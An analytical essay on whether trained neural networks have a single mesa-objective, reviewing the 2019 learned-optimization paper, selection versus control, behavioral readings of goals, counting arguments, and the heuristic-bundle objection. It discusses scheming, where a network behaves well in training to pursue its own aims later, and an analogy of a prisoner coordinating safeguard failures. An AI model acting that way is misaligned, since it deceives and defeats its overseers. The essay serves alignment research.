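# Critiques of attributing a single mesa-objective to a trained network

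## What it means to say that a trained network has a mesa-objective

A mesa-objective is a goal that a machine-learning system acquires in training and then uses in its own internal search for good answers or actions. Its designers don't specify this goal, and it may differ from the objective they trained the system on. Several arguments in AI safety depend on the assumption that a capable trained network could have one such goal. Some critics doubt that networks search at all. Others think a network has many influences on its behavior, each tied to certain situations, but no overall goal. Still others think that attributing a goal to a network only describes its behavior, not anything inside it.

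### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, as a list of numbers and transforms it in successive layers into another list of numbers. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats a network as a "parameterized function class", meaning that once the layout is fixed, each setting of the parameters gives a different function. The developers choose a loss, a formula that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make the loss smaller.

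The usual training algorithm is gradient descent. Suppose a network has a single parameter w and predicts w times its input x, and the only training example is x = 2 with the right answer 6. At w = 1 the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so increasing w slightly reduces the error. A step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 2.6, the prediction to 5.2 and the error to 0.64. Training a large network adjusts billions of parameters at once in this way, over very many steps. Apart from coarse penalties, such as one on large parameters, the loss depends on the network's outputs and not on how the network computes them.

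### The 2019 definition

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through parameter settings for those with a low loss. They call it the base optimizer, and they call the loss or reward it works with the base objective. If the network it produces also fits the definition, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion used in its search is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running this kind of algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it.

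The definition depends on how a network works internally, a choice that critics dispute. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes an ordinary image classifier for low error, but the classifier need not optimize anything when it labels a picture. As an example of a network that does optimize, Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a game-playing network that plans by searching a tree of predicted future states. Its designers built in the tree search, but the 2019 paper suggests that training could produce something similar even when no one builds it in.

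Why would the mesa-objective differ from the base objective? Write B for the base objective, M for the mesa-objective, θ for the parameters and π for a policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs. On the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy by its own lights, the 2019 account comes down to two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))]

π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)]

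Training selects the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective B, and the network selects the policy that does best on its mesa-objective M. The training criterion doesn't include M, so training influences M only through the behavior M produces on the training data.

Suppose the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. If the reward depends on the lamp, a network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. A process that selects on behavior cannot separate them, even though the timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp. Hubinger and colleagues add that a stand-in objective can take less computation to use than the real one. They give the example of evolution, which selects for the spread of genes but produced people who care about food, company and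 pain. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that many objectives agree with the base objective on the training data but few agree with it everywhere, so most mesa-optimizers that perform well in training should have an objective that differs from the base objective outside the training data. I would not put much weight on the count alone, because training does not pick objectives uniformly at random.

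In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger attributed the outcome to the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

### Four conditions

Anyone who attributes a single mesa-objective to a network is committed to four claims about it:

1. On a given input, the network forms several internal candidates, such as routes, plans or hypotheses.
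2. The network explicitly represents a criterion that can score them.
3. The scores determine which candidate shapes the output.
4. The same criterion does this on every input.

The quoted definition contains the claims about candidates, representation and selection. Sameness across inputs is what the word "single" adds. A network could compare routes by length in small mazes and by number of turns in large ones. It would be searching under an explicit criterion every time, and there would still be no one objective to name. (One can always paste the two criteria together into a function that checks the size of the maze first. If that counts as a single criterion, then everything does, and the attribution no longer predicts what the network will do in a maze of a new kind.)

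The 2019 paper largely assumes that a network has the same objective in every situation. In the two lines above, M depends only on the parameters, so a finished network has exactly one M. The derivation doesn't show that a network which searches in two situations must use the same criterion in both. Hubinger and colleagues come closest to stating the assumption in a footnote, where they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They call this reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. Anyone who cites them for "the" mesa-objective of a network makes the same assumption, usually without mentioning the footnote.

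A maze example illustrates the conditions for having a mesa-objective. Two networks reach a junction with three corridors, and both go straight ahead. The searching network predicts the distance to the exit along each corridor (9 steps to the left, 4 ahead, 7 to the right) and takes the shortest. The rule-following network matches the pattern of walls to a stored rule, "with walls like these, go ahead". If the two agree at every junction of every training maze, their losses are identical, so loss alone does not lead gradient descent to favor either network.

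The two networks differ internally. If an experimenter changes the searching network's predicted distance on the left from 9 to 2, it turns left. The rule-following network has no such number to change. In an unfamiliar maze, the searching network can still compare distances, provided its predictions remain accurate, while the other applies whichever rule happens to match. By the 2019 definition, only the searching network is an optimizer, even if the two made the same turns in every maze anyone could build.

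The searching network can also have the wrong objective. In Hubinger's example on AXRP, every training maze has a green arrow at its end, so a network that minimizes its distance to the arrow looks perfect in training. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, it may navigate skillfully to the arrow and stop there. A bundle of rules would more likely get lost. The worry about mesa-objectives is mostly that a network could stay competent in new situations while pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

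### Networks that rank hypotheses

Mazes and lamps are matters of action. The question is less straightforward for a network that only estimates how probable various statements are.

The ideal for such a network is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the data. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true, and rescaling the products to sum to one. For example, wet grass could be due to rain, a sprinkler or neither. With made-up priors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and likelihoods of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the products are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.035. Dividing by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, so rain is the most probable hypothesis even though "neither" had a much higher prior.

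The sum is easy to compute with three hypotheses, but it has too many terms when the hypotheses include every combination of weather, plumbing and passing dogs. Amortized inference avoids the sum by training a network to output approximate posteriors directly. In the version that *From Mice to Trains* (2026) describes, researchers simulate many pairs of hidden causes and resulting data, then train a network to map the data to a distribution over the causes. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and reusing the network on new data takes a negligible amount.

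A statistician who applies Bayes' rule by hand lists candidate hypotheses and scores them. An amortized network has learned to produce the same numbers, and it may do so without listing any candidates. So the fact that its outputs rank hypotheses is no evidence that it runs a ranking procedure internally.

The most developed proposal for a system of this kind is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain observations with an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length. If each extra bit halves it, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable.

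In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) arrange the parts somewhat differently. A Predictor takes a statement and a context and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. It can answer immediately or call on an Explainer, a learned model that proposes latent statements, which are relevant statements whose truth the data do not directly record. For example, if the question is whether a mathematical conjecture follows from some axioms, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to the statements in the sketch, and the final answer averages over several such proposals.

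Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The data mark most text as something that someone claimed, so "the minister said the bridge is safe" is not recorded as "the bridge is safe". This should make the Predictor less likely to imitate the people who wrote the text. Training is also consequence-invariant, meaning that it never selects a predictor because of what deploying its predictions would bring about. For now this is more a design than a system that anyone could inspect. The 2026 paper, for instance, gives requirements for marking text but no completed algorithm.

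### From accuracy to a goal

The worry about such a Predictor rests on a four-step argument. Training rewards accurate probabilities, and internal search makes probabilities more accurate. A search needs a criterion for choosing, and that criterion generalizes into a preference about the world when the network receives inputs unlike its training data.

That training rewards accuracy is true by design. That search helps is a hypothesis, and Hubinger and colleagues support it with a toy model. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. Spending f(x) of them buys a network that can do x bits of search for itself whenever it runs. The rest must be spread over all N situations, so the total for each situation is

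(P − f(x))/N + x

If f is smooth and grows steeper, and P is large enough, the best x is the one at which f′(x) = N. This means adding search until one more bit of it would require giving up N bits of tuning. Training should therefore favor more search in more varied environments. Brevity can also favor search. A general maze solver can be shorter than the full list of turns through one long maze, so a process biased toward short programs might find the solver even if it only ever saw that maze.

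Both arguments are suggestive at best. The toy model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which leaves out heuristics that work across many situations, the obvious alternative to search. Hubinger and colleagues grant that well-tuned heuristics seem more likely than search when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, as they did with many models of the time.

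The Scientist AI design has one feature that could make a learned optimizer more likely and another that could make one less likely. Its Predictor must forecast what people will do, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) lists modeling humans among the things that make a learned optimizer more likely, because a network can reuse machinery for reasoning about people's planning to do its own planning. But the Explainer already supplies proposals for the Predictor to weigh, and the paper argues that a network gains less from learning search when designers have built search in.

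A search needs a criterion almost by definition, since generating candidates without a way to choose among them would not improve accuracy. Hubinger said on AXRP that a criterion with that much selection behind it "has become an objective of sorts". The qualifier "of sorts" matters because a Predictor's criterion might be how well a hypothesis fits the evidence. This is an epistemic criterion, which ranks beliefs, not possible states of the world. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By that standard, a chess program that favors winning has a goal, but a classifier trained in the ordinary way to assign accurate probabilities does not. The classifier would acquire a preference if its makers gave one class double weight.

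So the chain depends on its last step, for which the 2019 paper provides little direct support. The stand-in objectives in its examples (red objects, button presses, dust in a vacuum cleaner) are about the world from the start, and none of them began as a standard for beliefs. The paper does offer the lamp problem in a new setting. "Choose the answer that best fits the evidence" and "choose the answer that will turn out to match events" can lead to the same answers on a fixed archive of past data. They can lead to different answers when answers can influence events, because a system that follows the second could do well by making the world easier to predict. The 2025 paper identifies this danger for an AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

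That shows how such a preference could escape notice in training, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce one. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues nonetheless listed an emergent inner optimizer among the objections to their design, and they answered with a safety argument that does not require finding the optimizer or ruling it out.

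## Deciding what the claim is about: internal mechanism, behavior or description

If a researcher watches a network run mazes and reports that its objective is to reach the green arrow, her claim can be read in three ways. On the mechanistic reading, she means that some part of the network represents closeness to the arrow and that the network uses that part to pick its route. On the behavioral reading, she means that the network will head for the arrow in a wide range of mazes, including ones nobody has built yet, and she makes no claim about its internals. On the deflationary reading, she means only that "it goes for the arrow" is a handy summary of what the network does, and that some other summary might serve just as well.

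The mechanistic reading requires evidence from inside the network, such as a route that changes when an experimenter alters a stored distance. The behavioral reading requires tests that distinguish between the candidate goals, such as mazes with the arrow in the middle or with an exit and no arrow. The deflationary reading requires the least, only that the summary be shorter than a list of the moves and predict them about as well.

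People can easily slide from one reading to another, such as from behavior to mechanism. They see a network persistently chase the arrow and say it has an objective, and then somebody proposes to find that objective in the weights.

### People, missiles and chess programs

The first objections to the mechanistic reading came soon after the 2019 paper. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett argued that humans fail the definition because most of their optimizing is implicit, even though they are supposed to be the model case of mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. He added in the comments that a brain making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so most of the optimization happens in whatever process proposes them. He saw little reason to believe that the brain then compares those alternatives against an explicit objective. By "explicit"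 he meant easy to extract, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

One commenter replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched through plans for ones that served an aim. Another mentioned people trying to get out of debt. Barnett granted that somebody who lists options and costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest would count, but he had in mind more typical human actions, such as walking around, looking for food or working at a job.

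A further reply uses the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads, exercises and socializes, though she would walk out if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends about an hour gathering information and planning his escape. Bob resembles Carol psychologically, but the prison's architect has to treat him like Alice. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, because all five would have to fail by coincidence, but Bob will arrange for them to fail together. On this view, explicit optimization matters if it explains more than a negligible part of a system's behavior, even if it doesn't explain all of it.

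The prisoner example answers Barnett on risk, but it makes it harder to attribute a *single* mesa-objective. Bob searches under an explicit criterion for an hour a day and does other things for other reasons the rest of the time. During that hour he meets the conditions about candidates, representation and selection, but he fails the condition that the same criterion operates on every input. If people are the model case, the example therefore supports attributing search only part of the time.

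Barnett's second objection was that a network can go wrong in the way the 2019 paper described even if it does no search. His example was a game with keys and chests in which "go to the nearest key" is a good proxy for the reward. A simple network could follow the wall until a key comes into view, then move toward it. Its only selection happens at the end, where it outputs whichever action has the highest number, but an observer would suppose that it ranks its options by how many keys they bring.

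Abram Demski drew a more general distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Selection means generating many candidates, scoring each and keeping a good one. Simulated annealing, an optimization algorithm, does this by trying one combination of settings after another and outputting only the last. Control means steering a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course during its only flight, without comparing that flight with others. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer covers selection but not control, a choice that Demski thought was not obviously right. Under that definition, a missile that computes its course from a formula would have no goal, even if it used a simple model of where its target is going to work out how to reach it.

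The distinction between selection and control also affects how much a judge can establish. In selection, the judge can inspect both the options and the criterion, and can compare the winner with an option drawn at random. For a controller, the judge has to imagine what else it might have done. The controller may not contain a criterion, and Demski concluded that there is then no correct one to measure against. Attributing a mesa-objective to a pure controller would be false as a claim about its mechanism, but could still be useful as a claim about its behavior, for example to someone trying to evade a missile.

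Many systems combine control with search. A chess program is a controller, since it plays each game once and cannot take back a bad move, but it chooses every move by searching through thousands of continuations. So a network may contain an optimizer without being one. For example, a question-answering network might find the shortest drive between two towns by generating routes and comparing their lengths, but simply recall the capital of Peru. "Fewest miles" is an explicit criterion that determines which route it gives, but nobody would call it the network's objective. An experimenter who finds a search inside such a network would also have to show that the search governs what the network does in general before claiming to have found its mesa-objective.

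### Goals read off from behavior

In the discussion under Barnett's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered an alternative that doesn't require search. He distinguished three worries. The most general is that a network behaves badly in new situations in some arbitrary way. The most specific is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. The intermediate worry is that it behaves badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal that differs from the base objective. Shah thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away with the specific worry, and he wished that they had the intermediate one. He described the risk as that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective does not, where "objective" means whatever goal best explains its behavior.

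The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls that way of assigning goals the intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. The key-seeking network has a goal in this sense. On a board with plenty of keys and few chests, it competently goes on collecting keys it cannot use.

In the same thread, one of the 2019 paper's authors accepted much of this. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but he wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it, which he thought made sense even under the intentional stance. So Barnett's objection can completely defeat the mechanistic reading and leave the practical worry roughly unchanged.

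If a mesa-objective is an explicit part of the network, researchers might be able to use interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) to find and check it before anyone deploys the network. Barnett and Shah both noted that this plan fails for a system that is risky without an explicit objective.

A behavioral definition also has to be made precise, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) see difficulties with this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a decision as directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision optimizes for that goal" predicts it well. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every junction scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Without the cheese, no path is better than any other, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any.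 MacDermott and colleagues show that the score is zero for a goal the system cannot affect, which covers this case. Rajcic and Søgaard respond by replacing the cheese with a black hole. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, and whether its choices "affect" the outcome depends on how one sets up the model. A method by Everitt and colleagues may help with such cases because it first estimates what a system is able to do and then measures how much of that ability the system uses toward the goal.

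Deciding how specifically to describe the goal is a harder problem. The same run through a maze fits a mouse that wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. Placing a red arrow and a green square in opposite corners would show whether the maze network goes for arrows or for green things, but more candidates always remain. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure. Their cases support the weaker claim that a measurement is relative to a list of candidate goals and a range of situations, both of which a careful experimenter can state. It may be worth knowing whether the network seeks arrows or green things even when nobody needs to know whether it would prefer a slightly darker green.

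The test also has to be one that a goal could affect. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* examines whether the preferences that language models express when choosing between pairs of outcomes also work as incentives. This requires tasks on which trying harder improves the result. Strongly instructing the models to do well brought no improvement on three standard benchmarks of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because they were already doing their best, so an incentive was unlikely to have a visible effect there. The same instruction did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, so the experiments used those tasks. Consistent choices between pairs are weak evidence of a desire, and a desire that never changed how a system works on any task would be a desire only in a limited sense.

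### The argument from the number of possible goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and deny that there is a true goal underneath the behavior. They are responding to a counting argument for expecting scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, had set out this argument. The argument is that a network that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be well-behaved would serve nearly all of them. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the networks that earn a high reward, and other things equal, training should produce a schemer. The 2019 paper makes a similar argument by counting possible mesa-objectives.

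Belrose and Pope reply with a parody argument that training should produce a network that merely memorizes its data, because more functions memorize the data than generalize beyond it. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes can do anything on other inputs.

One worked example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. Each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 100 million problems, with 19,999 different sums. The number of ways to assign a sum to every problem has about 430 million digits. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the problems. The number of assignments that get all 992 right also has about 430 million digits, and the share of these that do even moderately well on the remaining problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The network still learned to solve problems it had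 not seen.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can fit their training data and still generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data and obtained some with nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5% on the test, even though many of the bad networks were close to it in parameter space.

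The parody and the original both go from "there are more of these" to "these are more likely". That step needs the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favors one over another. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random within the circle gives 1/4. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the essay argues that the same is true of "a random goal".

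In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected count. Training adjusts parameters, so one should count parameter settings rather than functions, and simple functions have more settings. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a network has 20 bits of parameters. A general rule for addition uses 8 of them and leaves 12 free, so 2¹² = 4,096 settings compute it. Memorizing the examples uses 15 bits and leaves 5 to determine the answers to other problems, which gives 32 settings and at most 32 functions. Memorizing is therefore favored by up to 32 to 1 when we count functions, but the general rule is favored by 4,096 to 32 when we count settings. The corrected count predicts what networks do, so the essay's parody, in which counting functions implies that networks should memorize, fails against it.

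Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that the corrected count still favors schemers if the system is sufficiently capable. In his example, a network has planning machinery and a place for a goal. If the network can scheme, it will give the right answers in training whatever the goal is, so training doesn't determine the goal. A specification that leaves the goal open is also shorter than one that spells out "be helpful". Byrnes added that counting would be negligible evidence if this kind of scheming were ruled out for other reasons.

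Another commenter asked what the counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. It's a fair question. The corrected argument assumes, before counting anything, that the network has a separate place for its goal and can scheme to achieve it, so the count can't support those assumptions.

The same commenter brought up an experiment that bears on goals more directly. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right rather than to get the coin, so training did produce a wrong goal in the behavioral sense. But putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough for the system to learn the intended policy, even though astronomically many strange policies also fit the mixed episodes.

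Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting a counting argument cannot justify an estimate that low, because it removes a reason to believe in scheming without giving a reason against it. The estimate therefore has to rest mostly on the positive reasons they sketch briefly, such as that networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which might make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Carlsmith's report also discusses a route to scheming that doesn't involve counting finished networks, in which a network picks up a stand-in goal early in training and only later becomes capable of scheming for it. An argument that this route is likely has to be based on the order in which networks learn things.

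### Whether there is an inner goal to count

The counting dispute depends partly on what a goal is taken to be. Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that goals are explanatorily basic, meaning that the network has a goal and the goal explains its behavior. They call their own view, a form of the deflationary view, "goal reductionism". On this view, the network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it convenient to describe the result as pursuit of a goal. Belrose later commented that the essay's attack on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for instance, would apply the principle only to whatever is explanatorily basic. If goals are basic, one could count goals and refuse to count behaviors, and the parody would lose its force.

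One argument against realism is that an engine able to serve any goal would have to learn and keep a great deal of information irrelevant to the goal it has. Training a network as a whole for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts, so training should not favor such an engine. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a fully flexible engine, but a weaker one against expecting partial separation, since evolution also optimized whole organisms and still produced distinct organs such as hearts and livers.

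Another argument is that even if a network runs an internal search, the search criterion doesn't matter much. Belrose and Pope discuss a hospital planning system that samples N plans for an operation from a language model, uses a classifier to estimate the odds that each leads to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. By the 2019 definition, this system is an optimizer with an explicit objective. Belrose and Pope say that "minimize the odds of a lawsuit" need not describe its behavior well, because the behavior depends as much on which plans the language model proposes. With a huge N, the system would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not blackmail the hospital's managers into canceling all surgery.

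The example is a good argument against naming an objective after what its designers had in mind, but a weaker one against the mechanistic reading. The criterion inside the system is "score low on this classifier", and one would predict endless cleaning from that criterion when N is very large. A judge who had found the classifier and studied its quirks would have known more than one who had only watched the system at small N. The outcome is also still bad, though uncreative, because the hospital never operates. The example does show that the criterion alone doesn't explain the behavior, since predicting which option the scorer will select also requires knowing which options the proposer generates.

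Belrose and Pope also compare goal realism to a mistake about evolution. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog aims at when it snaps at a fly. Most small black dots in the frog's world are flies, so the frog catches the same number of flies whether it aims at dots or at flies, and natural selection cannot favor one aim over the other. Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection was flawed. Belrose and Pope, following Alex Rosenberg, conclude that there was never a fact about which one the frog aims at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to produce networks that do the same.

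The worry about mesa-objectives is about what a network will do in situations unlike those in training. If a frog is surrounded by drifting specks of soot, it matters whether it responds to dots or to flies, however we describe its aims. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data can illustrate many contradictory patterns of goal pursuit, and that which of these gain influence in unfamiliar situations is a major open question. It is also the main question for anyone deciding whether to deploy a network.

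In a footnote, they give what may be their best argument. A system's goal cannot change without some change in what it would do in some possible scenario. If it could, the change would make no practical difference to anyone. So goals depend on behavior, and behavior is the more basic of the two. One can accept this and still want to look inside the system, because the argument covers every possible scenario and an evaluator sees only a few. In the maze example, changing the searching network's predicted distance shows something about how the network would behave in mazes nobody has run. A mechanism can therefore be valuable as evidence about untested behavior even if a goal is nothing more than behavior. The argument does rule out caring about a hidden objective that would not affect what the network does in any possible scenario.

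### Goals without a slot

Interpretationism is a position in the philosophy of mind that treats goals as real without requiring a particular internal state to correspond to each one. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, write that, on this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. For an interpretationist, unlike a deflationist, "the network wants the arrow" is true or false, and a better explanation of the network's behavior can refute it.

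*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a language agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and act. Over a day, the agent holds a long series of conversations, and a party gradually takes shape. Without the goal of bringing about the party, little would unify the conversations or explain why the party came together. For an interpretationist, this is enough to say that the agent wanted the party. The paper notes that on a related philosophical view, desires are dispositions to act, so how an agent would act is again what counts.

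On this view, finding representations inside a network isn't enough to attribute an objective to it. A network could represent the arrow without having any tendency to go there. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, but they treat as a separate question whether the models are disposed to act in the way that beliefs and desires require.

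Interpretationism suits the intermediate worry that Shah described, because it lets a critic of inner search still talk about goals that differ from the base objective. Its weakness is that two interpretations may explain the behavior equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard infer from Dennett's view that several intentional descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. An interpretationist then has to say that the network's goal is indeterminate between the interpretations, or look for a test where their predictions differ. If no such test exists, interpretationism differs from the deflationary view only in wording.

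### Trying to read a task from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested the mechanistic reading. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two classes that a straight boundary could separate, but the points came from different bell-shaped distributions in each task. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers, called probes, to identify a network's task from its raw weights, and tested them on networks left out of the probes' training. With enough networks for a meaningful result, both kinds of probe did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the probes' own biases could be responsible, but they favor the explanation that networks do not encode goals directly.

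The probe's failure to identify a network's task cannot show that the weights lack something the network has. If the two tasks call for different boundaries, anyone can identify the task by running the network on labeled points from both and seeing where it does well. The weights completely determine how well it does, so they contain the answer. If the tasks share a boundary, networks trained on either one have learned the same rule, and there is no difference for a probe to find.

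A probe can easily miss information that the weights contain. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight c, and that one task needs the product ac to be positive while another needs it to be negative. Weights of (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both solve the first task, and (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both solve the second. Training from random starting points will produce all four. The sign of the product identifies the task, but no linear probe can separate the two pairs, because each weight is positive half the time in both tasks. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply, but in a network with many units it would have to learn which products matter from at most 1,000 examples. If the networks in the experiment had only one layer of weights, this explanation does not apply, and chance performance on tasks with clearly different boundaries would need another one.

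Rajcic and Søgaard do not report testing whether the same probes could recover a property that the weights certainly encode, such as which side of the boundary a given point falls on. Without this positive control, a reader cannot tell whether the goal is missing or the probe is too weak to find it. Xu and Rivera, whose earlier study they criticize, trained their classifiers on activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, and not on weights.

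Most importantly, the networks in the experiment had no mesa-objectives to find, because a linear classifier does not generate candidates and score them. Its "goal" was the task its makers chose, which in the 2019 paper's terminology belongs with the base objective. The result does illustrate that many different settings of the weights can do the same job, so a search for one characteristic pattern may find nothing. A failed probe is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has no dangerous goal.

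Rajcic and Søgaard's better evidence comes from biology. They cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues showing that mouse brains track how far along the animal is in a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal by representing its progress through a familiar sequence, without explicitly representing the goal. On this interpretation, looking inside the brain revealed a mechanism for goal-directed behavior that is not a stored objective. A network might work in a similar way, and an experimenter who looked only for a goal would miss the mechanism.

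A successful probe would not be enough to identify a desire either. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers identifying desires by listing the functions that make something a desire and looking for an internal state that performs them. It argues that in central cases this method also needs evidence about behavior. A state that tracks the arrow might be a desire for the arrow, a belief about where it is, or a leftover that affects nothing. To tell which it is, an experimenter has to change the state and watch what the network does.

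### What becomes of the word "single"

If the claim is about internal mechanism, we can check whether a network has a "single" mesa-objective by counting the criteria it uses. Finding one criterion in one situation establishes very little, as the examples of the route-finding network and the prisoner Bob show. The attribution is wrong if the network uses a different criterion, or none, on any other input.

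On the behavioral reading, to say that a network has a single mesa-objective is to say that one goal predicts what it does across many kinds of situation better than a set of goals that each cover only some of them. The claim can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and it depends on the range of tests. A network that goes for the arrow in every maze up to a certain size has a single goal relative to those mazes, but its behavior in a larger maze may show that it has two. Interpretationists can use the same standard, though it gives them no reason to expect a single goal, since the best explanation of what a person does in a week mentions dozens of desires.

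On the deflationary reading, "single" describes the summary. One person may name a single goal to keep the description short, accepting some errors, and another may name more goals to reduce those errors, without either being wrong about the number. But a summary cannot cause what it summarizes, and the four-step argument about the Scientist AI's Predictor requires a cause, namely a criterion by which the network chooses among candidates. Anyone who makes that argument is therefore committed to the mechanistic reading and needs evidence that the network compares candidates at all.

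## Checking whether the network searches at all: the heuristic-bundle objection

A network that never compares candidates has no mesa-objective, and defenders of the heuristic-bundle view think that most networks never do. They see a trained network as a large collection of simple rules, each responding to certain inputs, with the active rules combining to produce the output. Rohin Shah described systems trained by reinforcement learning as "a grab bag of heuristics" that tend to earn a high reward. He expected the heuristics to become more general as systems improved, but not to separate into an objective function, a world model and a search. The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* quotes this remark and proposes such rules as a useful model of neural network computation in general.

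If the objection holds, the conditions about candidates, representation and selection all fail, as they do for the rule-following maze network. That network forms no candidates, so a criterion has nothing to score and no score can determine the route. The question of whether one criterion operates on every input therefore does not arise.

Rules can also be combined by voting. Suppose one rule adds 2 points to "left" whenever there is an opening on the left, another adds 3 points to "ahead" whenever the corridor ahead is long, and the network takes the direction with the most points. Nearly every network ends by picking the highest-scoring option, so if voting counted as search, it would be trivial to say that a network searches. The voting network doesn't apply a common standard to its options. Its points for "left" and "ahead" come from separate triggers, and no number inside it represents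 the distance to the exit.

### Working out an answer or recalling one

The AI researcher Beren Millidge drew a distinction that makes the objection more plausible for some networks than for others. Direct optimization means computing the best answer when the question arrives. Write s for the situation, a for a possible answer and U for the measure of how good an answer is. A direct optimizer computes

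a*(s) = argmax over a of U(s, a)

afresh for each s. Amortized optimization means fitting a function to answers that worked in training, then using that function on new questions:

φ* = argmin over φ of the sum over i of loss(f_φ(s_i), a_i)

Here φ stands for the parameters, and each pair (s_i, a_i) is a training situation and a good answer to it. For a new situation s, the system just evaluates f_φ*(s). A trained network that did direct optimization would be almost exactly what the 2019 paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

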